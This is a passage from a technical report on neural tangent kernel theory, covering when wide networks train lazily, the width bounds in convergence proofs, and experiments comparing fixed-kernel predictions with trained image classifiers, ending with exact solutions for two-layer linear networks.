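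St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the claim that lazy networks learn no features. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a subset of the English text dataset text8 and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. At width 10,000 the layer moved 4.9, and the largest change in any one neuron averaged 0.096. At width 30,000 the figures were 10.6 and 0.138. They conclude that the layer moves substantially even though individual neurons barely move.

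The kernel can stay constant even when the layer as a whole moves. At r = 0, Karkada's scaling gives a total change of order one, which is negligible only relative to the layer's length, which grows with width. But the scaling also implies that, as width increases, the total change should stay the same and the change per neuron should shrink. In this experiment both grew, and two widths are too few to show why.

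### How the proofs work

Scaling arguments describe the start of training. Proving that the kernel stays nearly fixed until the end requires resolving a circularity. The kernel stays nearly fixed if the parameters move little, and they move little if the error shrinks quickly, but the error is guaranteed to shrink quickly only if the kernel stays nearly fixed.

Zhao sets out the standard solution. Suppose that all eigenvalues of the kernel table stay between λ and Λ up to some time. The errors then shrink at least as fast as exp(−λt), even if the kernel moves within those limits. The parameters move at a speed of at most √Λ‖e‖, and adding this up over time gives a total distance of at most

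(√Λ/λ) ‖e(0)‖.

Raising the output scale by α multiplies both λ and Λ by α², so the distance falls as 1/α.

In the example with f = 100(ab − 1), suppose that the kernel stays between half and twice its starting value of 20,000. Then λ = 10,000 and Λ = 40,000, so the parameters move at most 0.02. Since the vector (a, b) starts with length 1.414, a move of that size changes the kernel by less than 3%. If the kernel ever reached half or twice its starting value, the bound would hold up to the first moment it did so. The kernel would then have changed by less than 3% at that moment, which is a contradiction. The kernel therefore stays within these limits for the whole run.

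The same argument works only for α above about 4.8. For smaller α, the distance bound is too loose to rule out a large change in the kernel. Yet in the exact solution, the kernel stays below twice its starting value for every α above 1. The kernel can therefore be stable even where the proof fails.

### How wide the theorems need networks to be

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a proof for networks with one hidden layer, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers the squared loss, gradient flow, smooth bounded nonlinearities such as tanh, and fixed biases. Each neuron starts with a copy that has the opposite output weight, so the initial output is exactly zero. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the error shrinks exponentially to zero.

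The width m must be large enough that the kernel is close to its infinite-width value at the random starting point and stays close during training. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel table over n training examples. In the proof, each neuron can move by an amount of order √n‖y‖/(λ₀√m), and the table can drift by up to n times that. The drift must stay below λ₀/4, so m must be at least of order n³‖y‖²/λ₀⁴. With targets of ordinary size, this is n⁴/λ₀⁴.

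Zhu evaluated both requirements for tanh networks with random inputs on a sphere, using numerical estimates of λ₀.

| Training examples | Input dimension | Width for an accurate initial kernel | Width for a stable kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 16 | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

This theorem guarantees that a network can fit 32 points only if the network has at least 10¹⁶ neurons. Halving λ₀ multiplies the width required for a stable kernel by 16, and two nearly identical inputs are enough to make λ₀ tiny. Zhu also found that a sharper estimate of the variance reduces the width required for an accurate initial kernel, by factors of 36 to 121 in numerical tests. This barely helps, because the width required for a stable kernel is still at least ten million times larger than the original figure for the initial kernel. Zhu concludes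 that the theorem certifies the classical theory but has little direct practical use.

Other assumptions lead to very different width requirements. *Experiments with Rich Regime Training for Deep Learning* (2021) cites a result for ReLU networks where the width needs to grow only as a power of a logarithm if the data are suitably separable.

Measured kernels change far less than in these worst cases. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) study networks with one hidden layer in which only the hidden neurons' biases are trained. The kernel value for two inputs is then proportional to the number of neurons active on both, so it changes only when a neuron switches on or off. Over a fixed training time, each bias moves by at most order 1/√m. A neuron can switch only if it started within that distance of its switching point, and about a 1/√m fraction of neurons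 do, so the kernel also drifts by at most order 1/√m.

They tested this with 30 training points and 3,000 steps of gradient descent.

| Width | Neurons that switched, per input | Kernel drift | Difference from fixed-kernel test predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 2.9% | 0.77% | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 1.4% | 0.28% | 1.5% |

The drift fell roughly as m^(−0.75), faster than the bound, partly because switches in opposite directions cancel. With about as many examples as Zhu's larger case, a width of 16,384 kept the kernel within 0.3% of its starting value. The theorem's width is more than 10¹¹ times larger, although the comparison is loose because Chaudhari and Moura trained only the biases and used a different nonlinearity. The last column shows that the predictions differed by more than the kernel drifted in every row, as expected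 when predictions depend on the inverse of a table with small eigenvalues. Measuring only the kernel can therefore understate the difference in predictions.

### Depth

For the kernel to stay nearly fixed, width has to be large relative to depth. *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Seleznova, 2024) studies fully connected networks whose depth and width grow together. The kernel's behaviour in these networks depends on the variance of the initial weights and biases, which determines how signals pass through the layers. In the ordered phase, signals from different inputs become more similar with depth, while in the chaotic phase, signals from even similar inputs drift apart. The boundary between the two phases is the edge of chaos, where information about the input survives through the most layers.

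Seleznova finds that the kernel's variability across random initialisations grows exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase and at the edge of chaos, but not in the ordered phase. She also finds that a deep network's kernel can stay constant during training only in the ordered phase. So a 100-layer network of width 100 can behave quite differently from what the infinite-width theory predicts, even though a three-layer network of the same width follows the theory fairly well.

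A constant kernel may still be useless for learning. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) takes the width to infinity before increasing the depth. In the ordered and chaotic phases, the kernel converges exponentially fast with depth to the same value for every pair of inputs. At the edge of chaos, the kernel divided by depth converges much more slowly, to a form that depends only on whether two inputs are identical. In all three cases, a sufficiently deep fixed kernel contains almost no information about which inputs are similar. So in Seleznova's ordered phase, the only one where a deep kernel can stay fixed, the kernel quickly becomes uninformative as depth increases.

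Hayou and colleagues compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with training of the linearised network on MNIST digits. At depth 3, both methods learned from every initialisation tested. At depth 30, both learned only when the network was initialised on the edge of chaos. At depth 300, stochastic gradient descent still learned from that initialisation, while the linearised network stayed near the 10% accuracy of random guessing. The fixed-kernel description must therefore leave out something that allowed the 300-layer networks to learn.

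St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the deep limit need not be trivial. They study infinitely wide ReLU networks whose depth grows with the size of the dataset, but much more slowly, and they stop training early, at a time that depends on both. Under these conditions the predictions remain well behaved and still depend on the data. The proof holds for any set of distinct points on a sphere.

The two results are compatible because they take different limits. Only Hayou and colleagues keep the dataset fixed as depth grows. The later theorem shows that deep fixed kernels can be informative if the dataset is large enough for their depth, but it gives no reason to expect a 300-layer kernel to work on MNIST. St-Arnaud and colleagues also exclude Seleznova's setting, because their ratio of depth to width is effectively zero. They argue that small ratios are normal in practice.

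### Large learning rates

With a fixed kernel, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in eigenmode i by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the mode's eigenvalue. The error shrinks only if η is below 2/λᵢ, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit on η for the whole network. Above this limit, the linearised network diverges, but the original network may not, because its kernel can change.

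In the lazy example with f = ab, a = 10 and b = 0, the initial kernel value is 100, so the learning rate limit is η = 0.02. With η = 0.03, the linearised network's error doubles in size and changes sign at every step. The original network does almost the same for the first few steps, and the size of its error grows from 1 to 28.6 by the sixth. By then the steps are large enough to shrink a substantially. The kernel drops to 13 at the next step, well below the limit of 2/η ≈ 67 for this learning rate, and training converges with a kernel value of about 7.5. Whether this network stays lazy therefore depends on the learning rate, even when the initial weights are the same.

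In larger networks, the curvature of the loss can instead rise during training until it reaches 2/η and then stay close to that value, which is known as the edge of stability. In the linearised network with squared loss, the largest curvature equals the largest eigenvalue of the kernel and never changes, so a run that reaches the edge of stability from below has left the lazy regime. Karkada suggests that rich training and the effects of large learning rates are related, since rich networks have larger gradient multipliers, but leaves separating them to future research.

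### Long training with cross-entropy

Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes and a single output f, the loss on a positive example is ln(1 + exp(−f)), which approaches zero as f grows but never reaches it. As Seleznova notes, the loss has no minimum at finite parameter values, so gradient descent keeps moving the parameters away from the origin.

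Chizat and colleagues show that if the initial output is zero and training lasts for a fixed time, a large enough output scale makes training lazy for any loss with suitably smooth gradients, including cross-entropy. However, the scale required may grow exponentially with the training time. Their guarantee for unlimited time needs a strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature stays above some positive value. The squared loss meets this condition, but cross-entropy does not, because it flattens as the network grows more confident.

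In the example f = α(ab − 1), the kernel grows by a fraction f/α. With α = 100 and the squared loss, f stops at 1 and the kernel grows by 1%. With cross-entropy, f keeps growing. The kernel has grown by 5% when f reaches 5, where the network assigns the correct class a probability of 99.3%, and by 10% when f reaches 10. Because f grows only logarithmically with time, going from 5 to 10 takes more than a hundred times as long as going from 0 to 5. Training with cross-entropy therefore leaves the lazy regime slowly, and a run that stops at moderate confidence can remain lazy throughout.

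## Fixed-kernel predictions compared with trained networks

Researchers have used four main tests to compare fixed-kernel predictions with networks trained from random initial weights. They measure how far the kernel moves during training, track the outputs of the linearised and full networks over time, or compare either final accuracy or how quickly the error falls as the dataset grows. These tests can lead to different conclusions. For example, a network's kernel can change a great deal during training even though the network's final accuracy matches that of its starting kernel.

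### What each test can show

To measure kernel movement, one compares the tables of kernel values on the same inputs before and after training. A common measure is kernel alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

Alignment can be high even when the kernel has changed in ways that matter. The two nearly identical inputs from earlier have the kernel table [[1, 0.98], [0.98, 1]]. If training lowers the off-diagonal value to 0.90, the alignment between the old and new tables is 0.999, but the smaller eigenvalue rises from 0.02 to 0.10, so the network learns the difference between the two inputs five times as fast. Alignment is also unaffected by changes in the kernel's overall size, such as the hundredfold growth in the toy network abx.

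A more direct test is to train a network and its linearised version from the same initial weights and compare their outputs during training. The result depends on whether they are compared at equal times or at equal training loss. The full network trains faster when its kernel grows, so the two can reach similar functions at different times.

Final accuracy is the easiest measure to compare, but the least informative. Two classifiers that are each 77% accurate can disagree on up to 46% of images, so they may have learned different functions despite their equal accuracy. If their accuracies differ, the cause may be that one model hasn't finished training rather than that the kernel moved.

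The remaining test compares how fast test error falls as the training set grows. The error often falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and β is the exponent. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) argue in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that exponents are a better basis for comparison than accuracy at a single dataset size. Which model is more accurate can change with the dataset size and the training settings, whereas exponents are less sensitive to those settings. However, measuring an exponent requires training on many dataset sizes.

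### Convolutional networks forced into the lazy regime

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with the output multiplied by α, for α from 1 to 10 million. They subtracted the initial output so that the network's output always started at zero. Test accuracy dropped as α grew and then levelled off. At large α, nearly all the ReLU neurons were active on the same inputs before and after training, as expected of a linearised network.

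They then widened VGG-11 eightfold and a ResNet sevenfold, to give the lazy versions a better chance, and trained them with cross-entropy.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised (α = 10⁷) | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised (α = 10⁷) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The test accuracies differ by 28 and 34 points, but the training accuracies show that the linearised networks had not fitted the data, despite having more than enough parameters to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues of the kernel are so much smaller than the largest that fitting the corresponding modes would take an impractical number of steps at any stable learning rate.

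Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, had the same problem with a linearised convolutional network that uses global average pooling, which averages features over all image positions before the output. After more than 10 million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%. They attribute this to pooling, which earlier work showed worsens the conditioning by a factor equal to the number of pixels (1,024 for CIFAR-10).

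So unfinished training accounts for part of the gap in the table. Chizat and colleagues also cite methods that reach 82% to 84% on CIFAR-10 without learning any representation, so a fixed representation can do better than these linearised networks did. In their experiment, forcing a standard network into the lazy regime greatly reduced its accuracy under ordinary training, which is strong evidence that the standard network wasn't already lazy.

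In a synthetic test, a network with 50 hidden neurons learned from 1,000 outputs of a network with three, using 100-dimensional inputs. Generalisation worsened as larger initial weights made training lazier. With small initial weights, neurons could turn towards the three directions that determined the outputs, whereas in the lazy regime they barely moved.

### Infinite-width kernels against finite networks

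One can avoid the slow optimisation by computing the infinite-width kernel exactly and solving the kernel regression directly. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) presents an efficient algorithm for doing this with convolutional networks. The kernel of an 11-layer network with global average pooling reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 10 percentage points higher than the best previous result for a fixed Gaussian process kernel.

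They measured a gap of 5 to 6 points between the kernel and finite networks of the same architecture. They trained these networks without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or batch normalisation (rescaling each neuron's activity during training), because neither has a counterpart in the kernel calculation. The gap is larger for a network trained with every standard technique. Even so, the comparison shows that much of the deficit in Chizat and colleagues' linearised networks isn't inherent to tangent kernels.

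Arora and colleagues also found that a kernel built from the random initial gradients of a practically sized network performs much worse than the exact infinite-width kernel. Even on a task as simple as telling aeroplanes from cars, linearising a finite network could lower accuracy by 5 points. "The fixed kernel" can therefore mean either of two predictors with quite different accuracy.

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on CIFAR-10 with some checks on other image datasets. Their standard networks were a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons and two convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons. One convolutional network used global average pooling and the other flattened its features into a long list. The researchers started with small learning rates, squared loss and no regularisation, then changed one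 practice at a time. Computing the pooled kernel for all of CIFAR-10 took about 1,200 GPU hours because it requires comparing every pixel of every image with every other.

In this starting setup, the infinite-width kernels outperformed the fully connected and flattened convolutional networks but did worse than the pooled convolutional networks. The fully connected kernel still did better when Lee and colleagues trained the finite networks with larger learning rates, weight decay and early stopping. They note that this dependence on architecture agrees with an earlier study of lazy training by Geiger and colleagues.

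The fully connected networks matched the kernels' accuracy only when Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of many networks with different initial weights. The fixed-kernel solution predicts this improvement, because averaging removes what is left of each network's random initial function. This is good evidence for the kernel account of fully connected networks, although two models can be equally accurate and still give different predictions for individual images. Lee and colleagues also tuned the ridge penalty for each kernel, which gave the kernels some advantage over the unregularised networks. Convolutional networks with pooling were much more accurate than the best kernels when their predictions were averaged, so random variation between networks doesn't explain that difference.

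Several ordinary training practices break the correspondence with a fixed kernel. A larger learning rate added 1 to 2 points for the fully connected and pooled networks. Weight decay added 1 to 2 points for every architecture. It pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the ridge in a tangent-kernel regression pulls them towards their initial values. For the flattened convolutional network, combining weight decay with early stopping added a further 10 to 15 points, which put the network above the kernels.

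Better data preprocessing can also help kernels. After Lee and colleagues rescaled the images to reduce correlations between pixels, the pooled kernel came within 1 to 2 points of its finite network. They also tested the Gaussian process kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer trains. It usually did better than the tangent kernel, which includes the contribution of every layer, so training the lower layers brought no general advantage on these tasks in the infinite-width limit.

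The learning rate can also change which architecture performs better. *Is deeper better?* (2020) compares fully trained networks with their tangent kernels at depths 1 and 7. At sufficiently small learning rates, the networks' test errors approach those of the kernels, and the deep network does better than the shallow one. But the shallow network does better when each uses its own best learning rate, so choosing between them based on the fixed-kernel prediction would give the wrong depth.

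### Small datasets

Fixed kernels do particularly well with little data. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) reports that a convolutional tangent kernel beats ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, by 1 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with between 10 and 640 training images. The paper suggests that the kernel's predictions vary less because they don't depend on random initial weights. It also reports strong results on tabular datasets.

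The kernel's advantage on small datasets is compatible with its error falling more slowly than the network's as data are added. Suppose that with 500 examples a kernel has an error of 30% and a network has an error of 35%. If the errors then fall as power laws with exponents of 0.213 for the kernel and 0.307 for the network, which Vyas and colleagues measured for an infinite-width kernel and a network, the network overtakes the kernel at about 2,600 examples. A comparison at 500 examples would therefore favour the kernel, and one at 50,000 would favour the network.

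### How the kernel changes during a run

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, examined the tangent kernel and the shape of the loss around the current weights at different points in training. They used the network's gradients at each point as fixed features for a linearised model. A kernel taken after a few epochs (passes through the training data) performed much better than the initial one, and further training improved it more gradually. This suggested that the network learns its kernel quickly and then trains almost as if the kernel were fixed.

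If the account were right, a practical theory might need to explain only the first few epochs of representation learning, because the fixed-kernel solution would describe the rest of training.

*Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) studies the kernel at the end of training, or "after kernel". Long used it in a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. For much of training, the support vector machine had considerably lower test error than the network that supplied the kernel. The network's gradients thus contained useful information that its predictions didn't yet reflect.

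Vyas and colleagues dispute the idea that the kernel changes quickly and then settles down. They trained a convolutional network on 64,000 images of dogs and horses from CIFAR-5m, took the kernel at many points during training, and fitted each one to the whole training set. For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel's performance barely changed, and the network's test error stayed close to that of its linearised version. After that, the two errors separated and the kernel began to improve. The kernel's test error fell along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes until the network's training error was below 5%, at 32 epochs.

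Their data are compatible with the earlier measurements, because the disagreement is about what counts as slowing down. If the kernel's error falls as the number of epochs to the power −0.3, it drops by 19% between epochs 1 and 2 but by only 1% between epochs 31 and 32. On ordinary axes the error seems to fall quickly and then almost level off, but on logarithmic axes it follows a straight line. Vyas and colleagues prefer logarithmic axes because training error and test error often follow power laws in time.

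Someone who wants to freeze the kernel after five epochs needs to know how much it still improves over the rest of the run, regardless of the choice of axes. A change that is slow per epoch can add up over many epochs. The half-epoch of agreement is so short that a plot with one point per epoch would miss it.

### How error falls with more data

Vyas and colleagues designed their main experiment to favour the kernel description as far as they could at finite width. They used the 1/√m scaling, squared loss and learning rates low enough for the linearised network to converge. They also used the same optimiser for the network, its initial finite-width kernel and the infinite-width kernel, so that all three would agree in the infinite-width limit. The task was to distinguish dogs from horses, and they used early stopping at the best point.

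| Predictor | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much |

The last column follows from the exponents. If the exponents differ, the gap between the models grows with the size of the dataset, so multiplying the kernel's error by a constant can't correct for it.

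The network's exponent stayed above the infinite-width kernel's, which never exceeded 0.219, under several changes to the training procedure. It was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher, 0.262 with one ten times lower, 0.294 with full-batch training, 0.310 without momentum, and 0.292 when the network was trained to convergence. Small steps and full batches therefore don't account for the gap, at least over the range of learning rates tested.

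Ordinary changes in width did not remove the network's advantage over the kernel either. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels in the first layer had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Because the network must eventually match the infinite-width kernel as width increases, this implies that a sufficiently wide network would do worse. Vyas and colleagues found the start of this decline at a fixed training size of 4,000 images. As width increased, the finite-width kernel's error fell towards that of the infinite-width kernel, while the network's error first fell and then rose. The decline was clearer on a task of telling odd from even house numbers, where using 1,000 training images made it practical to test widths of up to 4,096. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy increased with width in most of their settings, but the flattened convolutional network with the 1/√m scaling also did best at an intermediate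 width.

Vyas and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because practical networks have widths far smaller than the number of training examples, while the infinite-width theory assumes widths far larger. They also found that the higher-order versions of the kernel used in some finite-width corrections change substantially. Letting the tangent kernel vary while holding the next-order kernel fixed wasn't enough to match the network.

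### The kernel taken after training

Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n examples, then fitted its final kernel to the same n examples. The kernel's accuracy was very close to the network's. This match wasn't guaranteed, because they used the trained network's gradients as features but left out its predictions. Most of the accuracy the network gained over its initial kernel could therefore be recovered from its final gradients.

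The final kernel depends on how much data the network was trained on, though. To test this, researchers trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images and used each final kernel to learn from 500 further images. Performance kept improving as the original training set grew, with no plateau across the sizes tested.

They also fixed the kernel after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images and then used it with different amounts of data. The resulting exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097. These kernels already had much of the relevant structure built in, so a low exponent doesn't mean they performed badly. The kernel from 64,000 images did better than the one from 16,000, but neither matched the network's rate of improvement. Matching the network at every dataset size requires a new kernel for each size, which can only be obtained by training the network first.

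Wei, Hu and Steinhardt's results, mentioned earlier, show that formulas for the test error can work with realistic images and the kernels of actual ResNets. But the formulas predicted the error of kernel regression, so the results don't establish that one could have predicted the ResNets' own errors before training them.

### Easy and hard examples

Even when the initial kernel gives the wrong accuracy, it can indicate which tasks are harder. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) found that alignment between the target and a network's initial kernel gives a good ranking of how difficult tasks are for the full network. Similarly, in Karkada and colleagues' results for polynomials in the rich regime, the kernel's eigenvalues gave the right order of learning times but the wrong spacing.

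Researchers also use the kernel for such comparisons in practice. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes it as a diagnostic tool and lists transfer learning and the search for better architectures among its uses. In the depth comparison above, the ranking depended on the learning rate, so using the kernel to search for architectures could mislead.

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, asked whether linearised and full training also differ in how they treat individual examples. They replaced the network's output f with f₀ + α(f − f₀), where f₀ is the initial output, and divided the learning rate by α². Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, while α = 100 keeps the network close to its linearised version. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both values of α, starting from the same initial weights.

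They measured difficulty with a published score that estimates how often models classify an example correctly when it is missing from their training data. An ordinary photograph of a common kind of car would score high, and a strange or mislabelled one would score low. They divided the examples into ten groups by score and compared the two runs at equal average training loss. This removed the general speed advantage of the full network, which needed 200 epochs, while the linearised one needed 1,000.

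The linearised and full networks both learned the easy groups sooner than the hard groups, but the difference was larger in the full network. At the same average loss, the full network had made more progress on easy examples and less on hard ones than the linearised network. Kernel alignment, the alignment of the last hidden representation, and the share of ReLU neurons that kept their on-off state all stayed near 1 in the linearised network and fell steadily in the full one. Fixed-kernel theory therefore predicts the right order here but underestimates the difference in progress between easy and hard examples.

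This affects robustness to wrong labels. George and colleagues gave 15% of the training images random wrong labels. At first, both the linearised and the full network learned only the correctly labelled images, and their loss on the wrong labels rose. The linearised network began to memorise wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images fell to about 1.5. The full network began only when its own loss on those images fell to about 1.25, and it reached a lower test loss at its best stopping point. The fixed-kernel analysis of early stopping is therefore qualitatively right, but using it to choose a stopping point for the full network would be risky.

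### Predictions about optimisation, exploration and forgetting

If a network behaved like a fixed kernel, several practical problems would become easier. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi tested three of these consequences in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023). They used networks with the 1/√m scaling, except in some of the experiments on exploration, which used the default scaling of common software.

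Natural gradient descent, which rescales each step using the network's gradients, should converge very quickly when the kernel is nearly fixed. A theorem guarantees this under two conditions. Every eigenvalue of the initial kernel table must be positive, and the gradients must change by at most one sixth of the square root of the smallest eigenvalue as the parameters move within a certain distance of their starting point. Wenger and colleagues tested these conditions on a network with one hidden layer and 16 training points. The network met the eigenvalue condition at a width of around 500, but its gradients changed too much even at a width of 10 million. For a convolutional network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change was many orders of magnitude too large.

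The theorem therefore can't explain fast training in these networks. Natural gradient descent may still converge quickly in them, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for fast convergence. Wenger and colleagues also measured the change at random points at the edge of the allowed region, rather than along a training path.

Another consequence concerns contextual bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action and learns the reward for that action only. A standard strategy is to choose the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and γ times the uncertainty of that prediction. A larger γ leads to more exploration. Theory based on the kernel regime gives a value of γ and a bound on the total loss from bad choices when that value is used.

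On standard benchmark problems, the guarantee's value of γ was so large that the program spent almost all its time exploring. It often performed no better than choosing at random, and increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 worked best, though one would not know this value in advance. A method that used the network's own tangent kernel but estimated the size of the uncertainty from the data came close to the best result, so the kernel still provided usable estimates of uncertainty.

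The remaining consequence is that lazy networks should forget less as they get wider, because their parameters barely move. Forgetting here means getting worse at earlier tasks after training on a new one. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this prediction for networks with one hidden layer on rotated handwritten digits. When they trained wide ResNets on sequences of image tasks, forgetting decreased with width only if they stopped training early, mainly because the networks had learned each task less well and so had less to forget. When the networks trained to high accuracy on each task, extra width didn't reduce forgetting, and their weights still moved substantially.

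### A 2025 critique

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, claim that the equivalence between wide networks and kernel regression fails even in a simple setting. They generated 1,000 data points with 15-dimensional inputs from a Gaussian process whose covariance was a tangent kernel, and used two thirds of the points for training. They compared kernel regression with fully connected ReLU networks of width 10,000 and repeated the experiment 50 times.

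| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel used to generate the data, and its two-layer version | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Tangent kernel without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Gaussian process kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The values are root mean squared errors on the test points. The networks' errors are about three times those of the matching kernels. Because the data came from a kernel, that kernel is the best possible predictor and the networks couldn't have beaten it. But under the infinite-width theory, they should have approximately matched it.

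Liu and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind the equivalence may be too strong to hold in practice. Their experiment can't establish this, because they report neither the training error nor how far the kernel moved. The kernel solution corresponds to unlimited training, so networks with a nearly fixed kernel would also have done worse if training stopped before they had fitted the modes with small eigenvalues. A fair test would compare the networks with the fixed-kernel prediction at the same training time.

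Their other arguments are weaker. They point out that a second hidden layer reduced the networks' error by about 7% but barely changed the error of most kernels. However, they trained the two-layer networks for 6,000 epochs and the one-layer networks for only 3,000, so the extra training could explain the improvement. They also argue that the Gaussian process kernel shouldn't do as well as the tangent kernel, because it describes an untrained network. But regression with that kernel still learns from the training data. As Arora and colleagues explain, it corresponds to training only the last layer, so similar errors from the two kernels don't contradict the theory.

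### Which predictions hold

None of these experiments trained a transformer or a language model from random initial weights. The evidence comes mainly from small images and synthetic data, so we can't infer from it how large the gaps would be for text. In these experiments, a fixed kernel was most reliable for short training runs, small datasets and fully connected networks.

| Quantity | How the fixed-kernel prediction does | Main evidence |
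|---|---|---|
| Test error early in training | Close for about half an epoch | Vyas and colleagues |
| Accuracy of fully connected networks, averaged over initialisations | Close at small learning rates | Lee and colleagues |
| Order in which a network learns easy and hard examples | Right order, but too small a difference | George and colleagues |
| Accuracy of pooled convolutional networks without augmentation or batch normalisation | Roughly 5 to 6 points too low | Arora and colleagues |
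| Improvement with more data | Exponent too low | Vyas and colleagues |
| Best depth at practical learning rates | Can be wrong | *Is deeper better?* |
| Less forgetting in wider, fully trained ResNets | Wrong at the widths tested | Wenger and colleagues |

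## Derivations for networks whose representations change

With a fixed kernel, the rate at which a network learns each eigenmode depends on the inputs and the architecture, while the targets set only how much of each mode there is to learn. In the rich regime, the targets also reshape the kernel, so they affect what the network learns quickly, and line 3 is no longer a linear equation. A short derivation still works in several cases, but each requires giving up the nonlinearity, realistic inputs, random initial weights, or a final formula that can be evaluated without a computer.

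### The two-layer linear network

A linear network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices into and out of the hidden layer. It can represent only linear functions of x, but its kernel changes during training because its output is a product of parameters. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved its training dynamics in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

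They assume whitened inputs, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The data then matter only through C, the average of yxᵀ, which records how strongly each output correlates with each input. Gradient flow on the squared loss gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

A singular value decomposition splits C into modes, C = Σₖ sₖuₖvₖᵀ. Each mode pairs an input pattern vₖ with an output pattern uₖ, and sₖ is the strength of the correlation between them. In a table of animals and their properties, the strongest mode might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one robins from canaries.

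Now suppose that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, with strength a on the way in and b on the way out. The modes don't interact, and each one obeys

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

This is the toy network abx from the beginning of the report, trained on x = 1 with target s. Both a² and b² grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so their difference never changes. If a = b, the product p = ab obeys

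dp/dt = 2p(s − p), so p(t) = s / (1 + (s/p₀ − 1) exp(−2st)),

where p₀ is the starting value. The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches halfway at time ln(s/p₀ − 1)/(2s). The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2/s however small p₀ is, so smaller initial weights lengthen the wait but not the rise.

| Mode strength s | Half learned, p₀ = 0.01 | Half learned, p₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Duration of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
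| 4 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 2.20 |

With p₀ = 0.01, the rises overlap and the loss falls fairly smoothly. With p₀ = 10⁻⁶, each rise finishes before the next begins, so the loss drops in steps from 10.5 to 2.5 to 0.5 to 0. A fixed kernel on the same whitened inputs would learn all three modes at the same rate, so the order and the steps come from the targets rather than the inputs.

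Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 orthogonal inputs, each with 1,000 target features generated from a five-level tree. They trained a linear network from small random weights, where the modes do compete for hidden directions, and a network with tanh neurons. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both, although the competition and the nonlinearity shifted the learning times. They caution that the agreement for the tanh network probably depends on the problem.

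### One equation for lazy and rich training

The assumption a = b excludes lazy training. Dropping it takes one more line. Let q = b² − a², which stays constant. Since (a² + b²)² = q² + 4p², the product obeys

dp/dt = √(q² + 4p²) (s − p).

The square root equals a² + b², the mode's tangent kernel value. When |q| is much larger than 2s, this value hardly changes, and the error shrinks as exp(−|q|t) at the same rate for every mode. When q = 0, the value is 2p and the S-shaped curve returns. The earlier starting point a = 10, b = 0 has q = −100, and the other, a = b = 0.1, has q = 0.

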